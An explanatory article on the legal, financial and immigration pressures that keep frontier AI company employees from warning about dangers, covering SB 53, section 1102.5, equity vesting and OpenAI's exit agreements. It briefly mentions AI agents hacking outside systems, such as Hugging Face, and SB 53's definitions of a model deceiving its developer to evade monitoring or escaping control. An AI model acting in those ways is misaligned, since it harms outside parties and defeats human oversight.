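# Financial, career and immigration pressures that discourage AI company employees from warning

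## What the law protects, and why a right to warn can go unused

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their employees often see a problem with a new model well before regulators or the public do. An employee warns by telling someone who could act, inside or outside the company, that its AI work is dangerous, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Whistleblowing is narrower. It means reporting suspected wrongdoing, or a danger that a statute defines, usually to a manager or an authority. Retaliation is harm an employer does to someone for warning, which can range from dismissal to the loss of a project.

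Lawmakers took up protections for AI whistleblowers after May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI's exit agreements made departing staff choose between their shares and their freedom to criticise the company. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report violations, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

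California has since passed a law that partly addresses that complaint, and a bill in Congress would go further. But an employee whom the law would protect might still stay quiet for any of several other reasons. Much of the pay at these companies comes as shares that staff do not yet own or cannot yet sell. Few other employers do the same work, many staff hold visas that depend on the job, and a warning can feel like a betrayal of colleagues.

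### Who hears the warning, and what it is about

*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three audiences: the employer, a government body, and the public, meaning everyone else. In AI, it helps to separate the public from private outside experts, the organisations that test models or study their risks. One example is METR, which OpenAI let in for six days after its agents hacked the company Hugging Face in 2026, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). Some staff deal with such groups as part of their job, so telling an evaluator about a concern is very different in practice from leaking to a newspaper, although there is almost no legal difference.

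Whether the law protects a warning also depends on its content. Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a hypothetical case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that a user who gets past its safeguards could have it plan and carry out cyberattacks that cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and disable critical infrastructure. Under pressure to keep up with rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think anyone could get around, and misdescribes the test results in public. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether such a company would have broken any law. An employee who took the results in confidence to a government agency might therefore have had no recourse if the company fired them for it.

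### California's two protections

Most of the relevant law is Californian and governs only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. The older protection is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to employees in every industry. The section, as published in the State of California's *2024 California Code* (2024), bars employers from adopting rules that stop an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also bars retaliation. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of federal, state or local law. The section does not cover contractors or dangers that break no law.

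The State of California's SB 53 (2025), signed in September 2025, adds protection for warnings about danger alone, but only for some employees and some dangers. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. A "covered employee" is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an incident can be:

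- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test built to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

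Nobody yet knows how many people that definition covers, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading that covers anyone working on information security, because they protect the model weights, and a narrow one that covers only the few safety team members who handle catastrophic risk.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful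 human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes most of the danger in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, because a human attacker directs the model and tens of millions of dollars is far short of a billion. The employee could still have something to report, because SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids the large ones to make them about compliance with their own published safety frameworks. If the company's public account of its tests broke either rule, any employee could report it under section 1102.5. SB 53 thus made more conduct reportable under that older and broader protection, which the Institute for Law & AI counts as the act's major success.

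SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable risk, even if no one has died or been hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the act protects most warnings only after a death or injury, but those conditions are part of the definition of a critical safety incident, which is used to determine who is covered. The newspaper's account of how the act was narrowed is better supported. Drafts up to early September 2025 covered contractors, board members and every employee. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change to the newspaper, saying that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets.

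| Audience | Suspected breach of law | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Any employee (section 1102.5) | Covered employees, catastrophic risk only (SB 53) |
| An authority | Any employee, to any government or law enforcement agency (section 1102.5) | Covered employees, catastrophic risk only, to the state Attorney General or a federal authority (SB 53) |
| Private outside experts | None | None |
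| Press and public | None | None |

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in the report. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports a sincere hunch may therefore have no claim under the act if they are identified and the company retaliates.

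The rules of proof favour an employee who sues. The employee has to show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. A judge who has reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred can order temporary relief and keep the order in force during an appeal. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, who may stay silent after seeing what happened to a colleague.

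It is less certain that an employee could recover money for retaliation. SB 53 provides for lawyers' fees and leaves other remedies to other laws. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, predicts long and expensive litigation over what an employee can recover, whereas the Institute for Law & AI expects damages to be available. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a negligible amount for a company of this size.

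### Beyond California

On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The bill has not yet become law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill tracker, recorded no movement between the referral to committee in May 2025 and June 2026, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposal before passing it.

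For now, federal law gives only partial protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts protect people who report securities fraud and similar financial misconduct, so a safety concern qualifies only if someone can present it as a case of deceiving investors. In July 2024, OpenAI employees also turned to securities law, filing a complaint about the company's confidentiality terms.

Some US laws already protect employees who warn of a danger that breaks no law. Bullock and Arnold's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) list examples covering federal employees, railway workers and everyone employed in Illinois. New York's general whistleblower law also protects such warnings, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger of serious harm to even one person is enough. A safety researcher in New York may therefore have broader protection than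 one doing the same job in San Francisco.

The EU's AI Office has set up the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). The EU's whistleblower directive also protects family members, which SB 53 does not. This difference matters because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI, and an employer could punish one for what the other reported.

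### Telling outsiders

The gaps shown by the table's two empty rows drew attention in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, reserved judgment on the dismissals but explained the law in a statement that Nolan quotes. California protects whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who disclose to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that protects disclosure to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there "probably shouldn't be" one.

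The statement gives no reasons, but Bullock and Arnold had offered one the year before. They argued that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. Federal trade secrets law has a similar limit. It protects someone who discloses a secret to a lawyer or a government official, or under seal in a court filing, but not someone who gives it to the media.

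That reasoning works best when the recipients covered by the law can act on a warning, but in AI they often cannot. The Institute for Law & AI observes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a company has broken no law, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. The people best able to judge a strange evaluation result may work at the kind of private organisation that the law does not cover.

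Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public if they have already reported the problem and nobody acted within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or bring retaliation. They concede that such a rule would be new in the United States. It seems better than protecting either no public disclosures or all of them, though the meaning of "futile" would be much disputed in court.

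Today the company alone decides which outside conversations it permits. The dismissed researchers say they never dealt with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs, as Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a comment piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. OpenAI disagrees. Whoever is right, whistleblower law gives employees no independent standard for knowing in advance which contacts are safe.

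### Why a right might go unused

The case for thinking that employees stay silent even where the law protects them runs as follows.

1. A right to warn reduces danger only if employees use it.
2. Warning exposes an employee to particular losses: shares, a career, the right to stay in the country, friendships.
3. The law leaves some of these losses uncovered and repays others late.
4. Employees foresee this.
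5. So fewer of them warn than otherwise would.

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. Very low counts would fit the argument that financial, career and immigration pressures discourage warnings, but they would fit equally well if staff saw little to report or managers fixed problems early. An unused right can also do some good, because a company may behave better if it knows its safety staff could go to the Attorney General. If companies became more candid after SB 53 without anyone filing a report, the opening premise would be too strong.

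A study of what happens to employees who warn would follow them over time and compare them with similar colleagues who kept quiet. It would track whether they kept their jobs and shares, and how long they took to find their next job. Quiet forms of punishment make such a study difficult because nobody keeps a record of, for example, the projects a person did not get. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote anonymously expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

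The federal bill offers double back pay but does not mention shares or address immigration status. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on shares an employee has not yet earned as thin and contested. The usual example of delay comes from aviation, which has had its own whistleblower law for years. Wilson and colleagues recount that the federal investigation of a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower, took nearly four years, and that three more passed before he gave a deposition. SB 53's temporary orders are meant to prevent such delays. If courts use them to put people back in their jobs within weeks, the claim that help comes late will be much weaker in California.

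Surveys can show whether employees foresee the losses, and may also reveal mistaken beliefs. Another employee in the same report believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. For a Californian with reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law, that fear would be largely misplaced, since section 1102.5 bars employers from blocking such reports, but it would still deter reporting. People stay quiet because of the loss they expect, which may be larger or smaller than the one they would suffer. SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, either by a standing notice or in writing every year, so surveys before and after such notices could distinguish fear based on misinformation from other fears.

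The conclusion is the hardest part to test, because it concerns warnings that never happened. It also does not follow from the other premises unless the losses outweigh the reasons for speaking, and for some people they do not. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. All three spoke to the public, which California's whistleblower laws do not protect.

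Cases like these show that some employees do speak up, but not whether financial, career and immigration pressures lead fewer to do so. One way to find out is to compare employees who have much to lose with employees who have little. If visa holders and people still waiting for their shares warn as often as citizens who have already sold theirs, given similar knowledge of the dangers, then the argument that these pressures discourage warning fails.

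### Pressure with and without intent

Some of these pressures are meant to keep employees quiet. A non-disparagement agreement, for example, is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. Other pressures would exist even if managers wanted to hear every warning. Employers use vesting, the schedule on which granted shares become the employee's own, to keep people from leaving, and work visas depended on employers long before frontier AI companies existed.

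A rough test for telling retaliation from other pressure is whether the pressure would remain if nobody at the company minded the warning. A visa that depends on the job discourages its holder from warning even when nobody intends it to, but the pressure becomes retaliation if a manager lets the sponsorship lapse as a punishment.

Anti-retaliation law mostly depends on what an employer did to an employee and why. An employee who says nothing because a large block of shares vests in March has suffered no retaliatory act and has nobody to sue. Even when an employer acts deliberately, the reason can be hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues complain that almost no one can prove that a dismissal soon after an objection was retaliation.

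Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to borrow from the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, which makes it unlawful to impede communication with the Commission, whether or not a particular employee was deterred. Such a rule can apply to an intimidating contract before anyone has tested it, but not to a vesting date or an immigration statute. Deliberate pressure also tends to leave evidence such as contracts, emails and threats, while unintended pressure may be visible only in who speaks and who does not.

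## How pay in shares can reward silence

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, usually as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, normally the share's value on the day the option is granted, so it has value only if the share price rises. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share for free once they have met certain conditions, above all staying at the company long enough.

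The company promises the whole package in a grant at the start, and the employee earns it gradually under a vesting schedule. At a typical American start-up, the schedule lasts four years and begins with a one-year cliff, so someone who leaves after eleven months keeps none of the package. According to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, a quarter of the package usually vests at the end of the first year. The rest then vests monthly or quarterly.

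An employee who leaves loses any equity that has not vested, normally regardless of whether they resigned or were dismissed. They keep vested shares, but vested options are less secure because the holder has to pay the fixed price to turn them into shares, often within a few months of leaving. Some plans also cancel vested options if the company dismisses the holder for serious misconduct, and a company might count a breach of confidentiality, such as showing documents to an outsider, as serious misconduct. OpenAI went further and threatened the vested equity of departing employees who would not sign its exit terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, still refused to sign.

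Competition for staff has led some AI companies to shorten or remove the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI wanted new employees "to take risks without fear of being let go" before they had received any equity. The risks were presumably ambitious projects, but a cliff that makes people too cautious to try an unusual experiment probably also makes them cautious about telling a manager that a launch is unsafe.

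### What leaving costs, month by month

Suppose a company grants a new researcher 48,000 shares worth $100 each, or $4.8 million in all, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that. If the share price stays at $100, the researcher's position changes as follows.

| Months worked | Kept on leaving | Lost on leaving | Gained by staying one more month | Cost of a 10% price fall to someone who has just left |
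|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $4.8m | $0 | $0 |
| 11 | $0 | $4.8m | $1.2m | $0 |
| 12 | $1.2m | $3.6m | $0.1m | $0.12m |
| 24 | $2.4m | $2.4m | $0.1m | $0.24m |
| 36 | $3.6m | $1.2m | $0.1m | $0.36m |
| 48 | $4.8m | $0 | $0 | $0.48m |

If a researcher discovers a problem at the end of the eleventh month and expects to lose the job for raising it, waiting a few weeks is worth $1.2 million. Without a cliff, waiting would be worth only $100,000, because the other $1.1 million would already have vested. Abolishing the cliff would let a researcher dismissed after six months keep $600,000 instead of nothing, but the researcher would still lose the other $4.2 million.

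The amounts lost on leaving somewhat overstate the harm to the researcher, though. Unvested shares are pay for work the researcher has not done yet, and another employer would also pay for that work. If the share price never moved, a researcher who lost the job after two years and found an equivalent one the next day would be hardly any poorer.

A rise in the share price since the grant ties employees to the company. Suppose the shares in the example are worth $500 each after two years. The 24,000 unvested shares are then worth $12 million, while a new employer paying the original rate would offer about $2.4 million for the same two years of work. An employee who leaves permanently loses the $9.6 million difference. Anthropic's staff are in roughly this position, but with a larger price rise. Their outstanding options let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's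 IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), and the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83, about 28 times as much.

Companies also tend to give people they want to keep further grants, each with its own vesting schedule, so the unvested balance may never reach zero as it does in the table.

### Fear of forfeiture and interest in the valuation

Shares can discourage a warning in two ways. One is fear of forfeiture, because employees who warn could lose their job and, with it, their unvested shares. The other is interest in the valuation, because a warning could lower the price of the shares they already own. In the table, the amount that an employee would forfeit falls over the four years, while the amount exposed to a drop in the share price rises.

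If fear of forfeiting unvested shares keeps employees quiet, new hires and anyone with a large vesting date coming up should be the quietest. Resignations and warnings should cluster just after those dates. People should also speak more freely as soon as they have left, because the company has no unvested shares left to take from them. A reliable anonymous channel should help a great deal, because the company would not know whom to fire.

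If employees kept quiet to protect the value of their shares, the pattern would be different. Long-serving staff, who own the most, would be the quietest, and they would stay quiet after leaving until they had sold. Anonymity would do little to encourage them to speak, because a damaging story lowers the share price whoever told it. They would be more willing to raise a concern confidentially with a manager, since that does not move the price and may protect it if the manager fixes the problem.

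Some researchers expect equity to make people more willing to report. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that executives who hold stock should want to report fraud because long-term shareholders gain when it is stopped early. The paper also cites contrary evidence, including a finding by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) that unrestricted stock lowers whistleblowing. A plausible way to reconcile the two is that people who can sell at any time hope to do so before the bad news comes out, while people who must keep their shares will still own them when it does.

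How far this applies to AI is unclear. A fraud usually hurts the share price once it comes out, so long-term shareholders have a reason to care about it. But the harm from a dangerous model might fall mostly on people who own no shares in the company that built it.

An employee deciding whether to speak probably has more to lose from forfeiting unvested shares than from a fall in the share price. If a warning lowers the price by 1%, an employee with $10 million in vested shares loses $100,000, but being fired might cost them several million in unvested shares. Few individual warnings are likely to move a trillion-dollar company's share price by much more than 1%.

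The valuation may matter more through its effect on what employees believe. An employee whose wealth depends on the company has a reason to find its safety plans convincing, even if they never consciously weigh the money against the danger. This effect is very hard to measure, because such employees would sincerely think there was nothing to warn about and therefore would not appear in any count of suppressed warnings. Comparing the risk estimates of staff with large and small holdings would be a start, but people who already trusted a company may have joined it earlier and so own more of it.

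### How much money is involved

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis, puts this at 34 times the average for 18 other large technology companies in the year they went public. Adjusted for inflation, OpenAI's average is about 4.5 times Google's just before its 2004 listing.

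More is known about Anthropic, because it had to publish a prospectus before its listing on 19 November 2026. EconoTimes counts 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, worth $232.5 billion together at the offer price. That is an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Staff would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options and would also owe tax.

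The average is also a poor guide to what any particular person holds. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. If so, a typical employee has closer to $10 million than $44 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a lower CNBC estimate for the top group, of 400 or more employees.

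The restricted stock units are the most useful figure for judging employees' fear of forfeiture. None of the units counted had met their service condition on the day of the listing, so their holders had to keep working to receive them. At $83 a share, they come to about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. Staff would probably forfeit more than this by leaving, because some of the options must be unvested too. The figures leave out any shares that employees already own outright.

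These sources do not show how much of an employee's total wealth is in company shares, but for most employees it is probably more than half. An employee with $10 million in company shares would need another $10 million in houses, savings and other investments to bring the proportion down to half, and few people have that unless they were already rich.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his equity grant when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of it would have vested. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that its staff must stay for six before any equity vests.

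They would probably also have taken him close to the stock market listing, which he had good reason to expect. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

He wrote of both his employers, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. According to Huamani, he complained that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

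Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He accused nobody of breaking a law and described no particular hidden danger, so this was a warning in the broad sense but not whistleblowing.

Coxon himself brought up his shares, explaining that he had left before any of his equity vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He was answering some people's suspicion that AI researchers who talk about human extinction are advertising, since a technology that could end the world must also be worth a great deal of money. His original post had also insisted that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". This suspicion is the opposite of the usual worry, that shares keep employees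 silent. Whether shares discourage a warning may therefore depend on what it is about. News that a company has faked its safety tests would presumably hurt its share price, but a general statement that AI will soon be overwhelmingly powerful might not, and could conceivably raise it.

The loss made him easier to believe, but he still had a financial interest because he held equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own listing. He could have lost money on those shares if his posts had frightened investors away from AI companies in general, or he might have gained a little if they had hurt only Anthropic, whose main rival was OpenAI. There is no sign that either possibility influenced him, and he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

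Nobody has published the value of the Anthropic grant, so how much he gave up is unknown. The company-wide average would be a poor estimate, since someone hired in the spring of 2026 would have received far fewer shares than an early employee. If the grant vested over four years, the first instalment would have been about an eighth of it, and he gave up the rest too.

Coxon's case shows that an approaching vesting date does not silence everyone. It is weaker evidence of how much such dates matter in general, because he may have been unusually determined, or his OpenAI equity may have made the loss bearable. He also lost the grant because he resigned, not because he gave a warning. The two colleagues who publicly agreed with him had not resigned.

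Mills contrasts him with the researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. One would expect roughly this pattern if people wait for their shares to vest, but also if researchers take several years to become worried, or to become well enough known for a journalist to notice that they have left. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the dates of many resignations with each person's vesting dates.

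### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

The closest thing to systematic evidence comes from research on accounting fraud. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) asked whether companies that misstate their accounts give ordinary employees more stock options, and whether the options help keep those employees quiet. Accounting fraud usually inflates the share price, so an employee with options gains while the fraud continues and loses when someone exposes it.

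Call and colleagues studied 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. These companies made larger option grants during the misreporting than similar companies did, and larger grants than they themselves made in other years. From the start of the violation until its discovery, they granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their total shares, against 1.62% at the comparison companies. Fortune (2017) cites the study's finding that companies issued 14% more options while they were allegedly misreporting.

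Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options during the violation years were more likely to avoid any whistleblowing allegation. Call and colleagues consider their findings as a whole consistent with managers having a reason to use options to discourage reports.

In a published reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". The criticism seems fair, because no one assigned the options at random. A company with an inflated share price might grant more of them for innocent reasons, such as demand from staff or a shortage of cash. A booming company might also grant options generously and have contented employees who are not looking for fraud.

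A later study makes the innocent explanations a little less likely. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when ordinary employees' option pay goes up, so does earnings management, the practice of steering reported profits towards a desired figure. The increase came through real business decisions, such as when to spend money, rather than through accounting estimates. It was larger where the options were likely to give staff a stronger incentive and smaller where monitoring was more intense. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the results. The study is about earnings management, not whistleblowing, so it supports only the more general claim that options change how ordinary staff behave.

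The 2016 study's sample also contains only companies that were taken to court. It omits any company where options kept employees so quiet that nobody discovered the fraud, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one. The study cannot separate employees' interest in the share price from their fear of forfeiting options. An employee who exposed a fraud could have lost money both ways, because the share price would fall and the company might fire them before their options vested.

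Findings about misreporting apply only indirectly to safety researchers at AI companies. Misreporting is illegal, and US law offers rewards to some people who report it, but many AI dangers involve no lawbreaking and have an uncertain effect on the share price. A fall in the price can also hurt option holders more than shareholders. If the price drops from $83 to $79, exercising an option to buy at $80 would no longer make a profit, while a share loses only about 5% of its value. Anthropic's older options are more like shares in this respect, since a right to buy at $2.91 keeps most of its value through almost any plausible fall.

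The study makes it more plausible that equity discourages some reports, but it gives no figure that can be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's change of policy might provide better evidence. Its new hires have had no cliff since December 2025, whereas Coxon faced a six-month cliff at Anthropic. If cliffs keep people quiet, OpenAI staff in their first months should have raised concerns more often after the change, relative to staff at the same stage at Anthropic. The companies could check this in their internal records, although models from both companies broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, which would complicate the comparison.

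### Whether wealth makes people freer to speak

One argument is that the enormous sums employees make at Anthropic and OpenAI should lead to more warnings, because someone with $10 million can lose their job without needing another salary. A junior engineer at an ordinary company who has rent to pay and no savings has much more to fear from an angry manager.

One reply is that employees with valuable shares may not be able to turn them into cash. Staff at a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges it, and a stock market listing does not let them sell everything at once. Fore reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and a further 35% only after the company announces its results for 2026. The shares can also lose value while employees wait. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's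 IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the next. Over those two days, the value of 100,000 shares would have fallen from $11.15 million to $8.83 million.

This reply works for only some employees. A person with $10 million in vested shares could have raised about $1 million on the first day, before tax. That is enough to live on for several years, though they might still worry about the other $9 million. For the several hundred people with $100 million or more, a tenth is at least $10 million, so they are unlikely to be keeping quiet because they need the money. A recent hire whose shares have not vested has nothing to sell and is about as exposed as the junior engineer.

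Greater wealth should weaken the fear of forfeiture, because losing $5 million changes the life of someone with $40 million much less than the life of someone with only $5 million. But it strengthens the interest in the valuation, since someone with $40 million in shares loses more from any given fall in the price than someone with $1 million. Giving the money away does not entirely remove that interest. Fore notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy. Such donors still have a reason to want a high share price, because the causes they support would bear most of a loss.

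The objection seems right about dismissal, since rich employees can afford to lose their jobs, though they can also afford to leave quietly. It seems much less convincing about belief, because being rich gives them no particular reason to doubt the company that made them rich.

Anthropic's listing should make some of this testable during 2027. If staff have been waiting to sell shares before speaking out, public warnings and critical resignations should become more common in the months after the 2026 results, when they can sell much more of their stock. The increase should come mainly from people with large vested holdings and, if they kept quiet for fear of lowering the company's valuation, from those who have sold the most. If the people who speak up are again recent arrivals like Coxon, with few vested shares and many to forfeit, money explains less of the silence than the size of the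 grants suggests.

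## Exit agreements and company control over selling shares

Employees of a private company may be unable to sell even their vested shares, because the shares do not trade on a stock exchange and the company can refuse to recognise a private buyer. In February, nine months before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned would-be investors that any sale of its stock was void unless its board had approved it, so an unapproved buyer would not own the shares. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reports that by May the warning named eight trading platforms, including the well-known Hiive and Forge.

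Staff therefore sell mainly through tender offers, in which investors or the company buy their shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

OpenAI's early tender offers show how much this control can matter. The company had completed three by June 2024: in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and between November 2023 and March 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), which draws on an internal OpenAI document, reports that former staff typically sold months after current staff. In at least two of the offers, former staff could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Under those limits, an employee with $10 million in vested equity could have sold it all in one round, but would have needed five rounds after resigning, and OpenAI hoped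 to hold about one a year.

Former staff who had joined a competitor could not take part in the tender and had to sell separately, to OpenAI or an investor it had approved. OpenAI said that the law required it to give everyone in a tender certain information, and that it did not want rivals to see its finances or the terms of its deals with Microsoft.

These rules made resigning expensive even for employees with no criticism to make. OpenAI's exit papers also made a former employee's right to sell shares depend on what they had signed.

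### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox obtained hundreds of pages of OpenAI documents and emails about departing staff. OpenAI granted equity as "units" rather than ordinary shares. According to a letter in the termination papers, anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims, normally a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep those units.

The agreement they then had to sign went beyond a release. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Piper reported that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, they received only the vested equity they had already earned.

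The secrecy made the promise more effective because departing employees could not easily find out how earlier ones had responded, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because a contract required it.

OpenAI also left people little time to get advice, and most people signed. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, despite the 60 days in the letter. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review them. A company representative told another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

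One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his units and instead told him he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would still own the units, so the company could truthfully say it had taken nothing from him. But no stock market listing was expected, so a tender offer was the only realistic way to sell them. The exit papers also required anyone who wanted to sell to be in compliance with all company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

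OpenAI based these powers on the founding documents of the company that held its staff's equity. The documents allowed OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and gave it complete discretion over who could join a tender offer. Another clause let it buy out former employees at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Some feared they could get nothing, because they had been required to report the fair market value of each grant to the tax authorities as $0. A court would probably have looked at the price in recent sales instead, but a former employee would have had to sue to find out. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a repurchase at $0.

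Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, signed the letter with the 60-day deadline. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the agreement containing the secrecy terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the holding company's founding documents on 10 April 2023.

Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have, that he was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman may well have signed long documents without reading every clause, but whether he knew about the threat made no difference to an employee with seven days to decide, because the company's representatives were making it.

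### What OpenAI withdrew, and what it kept

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. People with enough bargaining power to obtain such a promise were probably senior, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed former staff bound by the clause.

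None of this settled who could sell shares. In late May, one former employee asked the company whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and had not received an answer by 11 June, when CNBC reported the exchange.

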